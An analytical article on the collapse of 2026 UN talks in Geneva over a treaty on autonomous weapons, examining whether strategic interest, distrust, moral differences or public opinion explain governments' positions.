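Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every important part of the proposal had drawn objections and was in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed wording. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another was to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

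Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions on the last night to win over Russia and the United States. They changed the protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a binding result. Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the talks ended just before five.

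The final text gives a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, but the member states will decide that only after the drafting is finished. Because the states decide by consensus, Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol in 2028, as they could in 2026.

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". That description is generous but has some basis, since the group's previous instructions, from 2023, were to formulate elements of an instrument, and it now has to draft the instrument itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to immediate negotiations on a binding treaty.

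States that want to go faster could negotiate elsewhere, where no single country could stop them. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention produced only partial limits. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out some of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

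### Moral codes or strategic interests

Differences in moral codes do not explain the dispute well, because governments with similar traditions often ended up on different sides. The United States sided with Russia against Ireland and New Zealand, with which it has much more in common morally. Britain declined to join France and Germany. The United States also voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. It voted against a similar one in 2025, after a change of president but probably no comparable change in the nation's moral code.

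Governments don't closely follow public opinion in their own countries. Britons gave the autonomous system the lowest rating in the nine-country survey, but their government did not join the Irish-led group. Italy's government joined, although Italians rated the system considerably higher.

Strategic interest explains more of the disagreement. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States, both leading developers of AI weapons, want fewer restrictions on building them. Interest can also lead a government to support a ban. New Zealand would give up very little under one, and Pakistan, which was calling for a ban as early as 2013, faces a much richer rival in India. Strategic interest explains the positions of France and Germany less well, since both have large arms industries and still wanted negotiations.

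Distrust could produce the same deadlock even between governments with identical moral views. Suppose two rivals both think it is wrong to let machines kill people, and each would honour a treaty if it were sure the other would. An inspector who examines a drone can't easily tell whether it will still wait for an operator's approval next year, because a software update could remove that step. Each government might then refuse to sign for fear that the other would cheat, and an observer counting votes would wrongly conclude that both opposed the rule.

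Some of the disagreement is moral. American officials have argued at the UN talks in Geneva that more accurate autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, so a broad ban might lead to more deaths. Supporters of a ban often reply that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. This disagreement between consequentialists and deontologists is important, but the surveys suggest that it divides people within each country, and often the same person's answers, more than it divides nations. The governments in Geneva describe their duties to civilians in much the same terms, and their dispute looks mainly like a conflict between their interests.

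The reasons governments disagree don't settle which of them is right, because a government can support a good rule for selfish reasons or sincerely support a bad one. Popularity doesn't settle it either. In August 1945, 85% of Americans polled by Gallup approved of dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities, but that figure won't change the mind of anyone who thinks the bombings were wrong. Widespread agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently than when they agree because they share an interest or have all heard the same argument.

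Polls also tend to miss the people with the most at stake. *Beyond Killer Robots* did not include any country where autonomous drones have reportedly killed someone. People in Zaporizhzhia might well want such drones to defend their city and also want them banned from attacking it, but a rule that applied equally to Russia and Ukraine could not satisfy both wishes.
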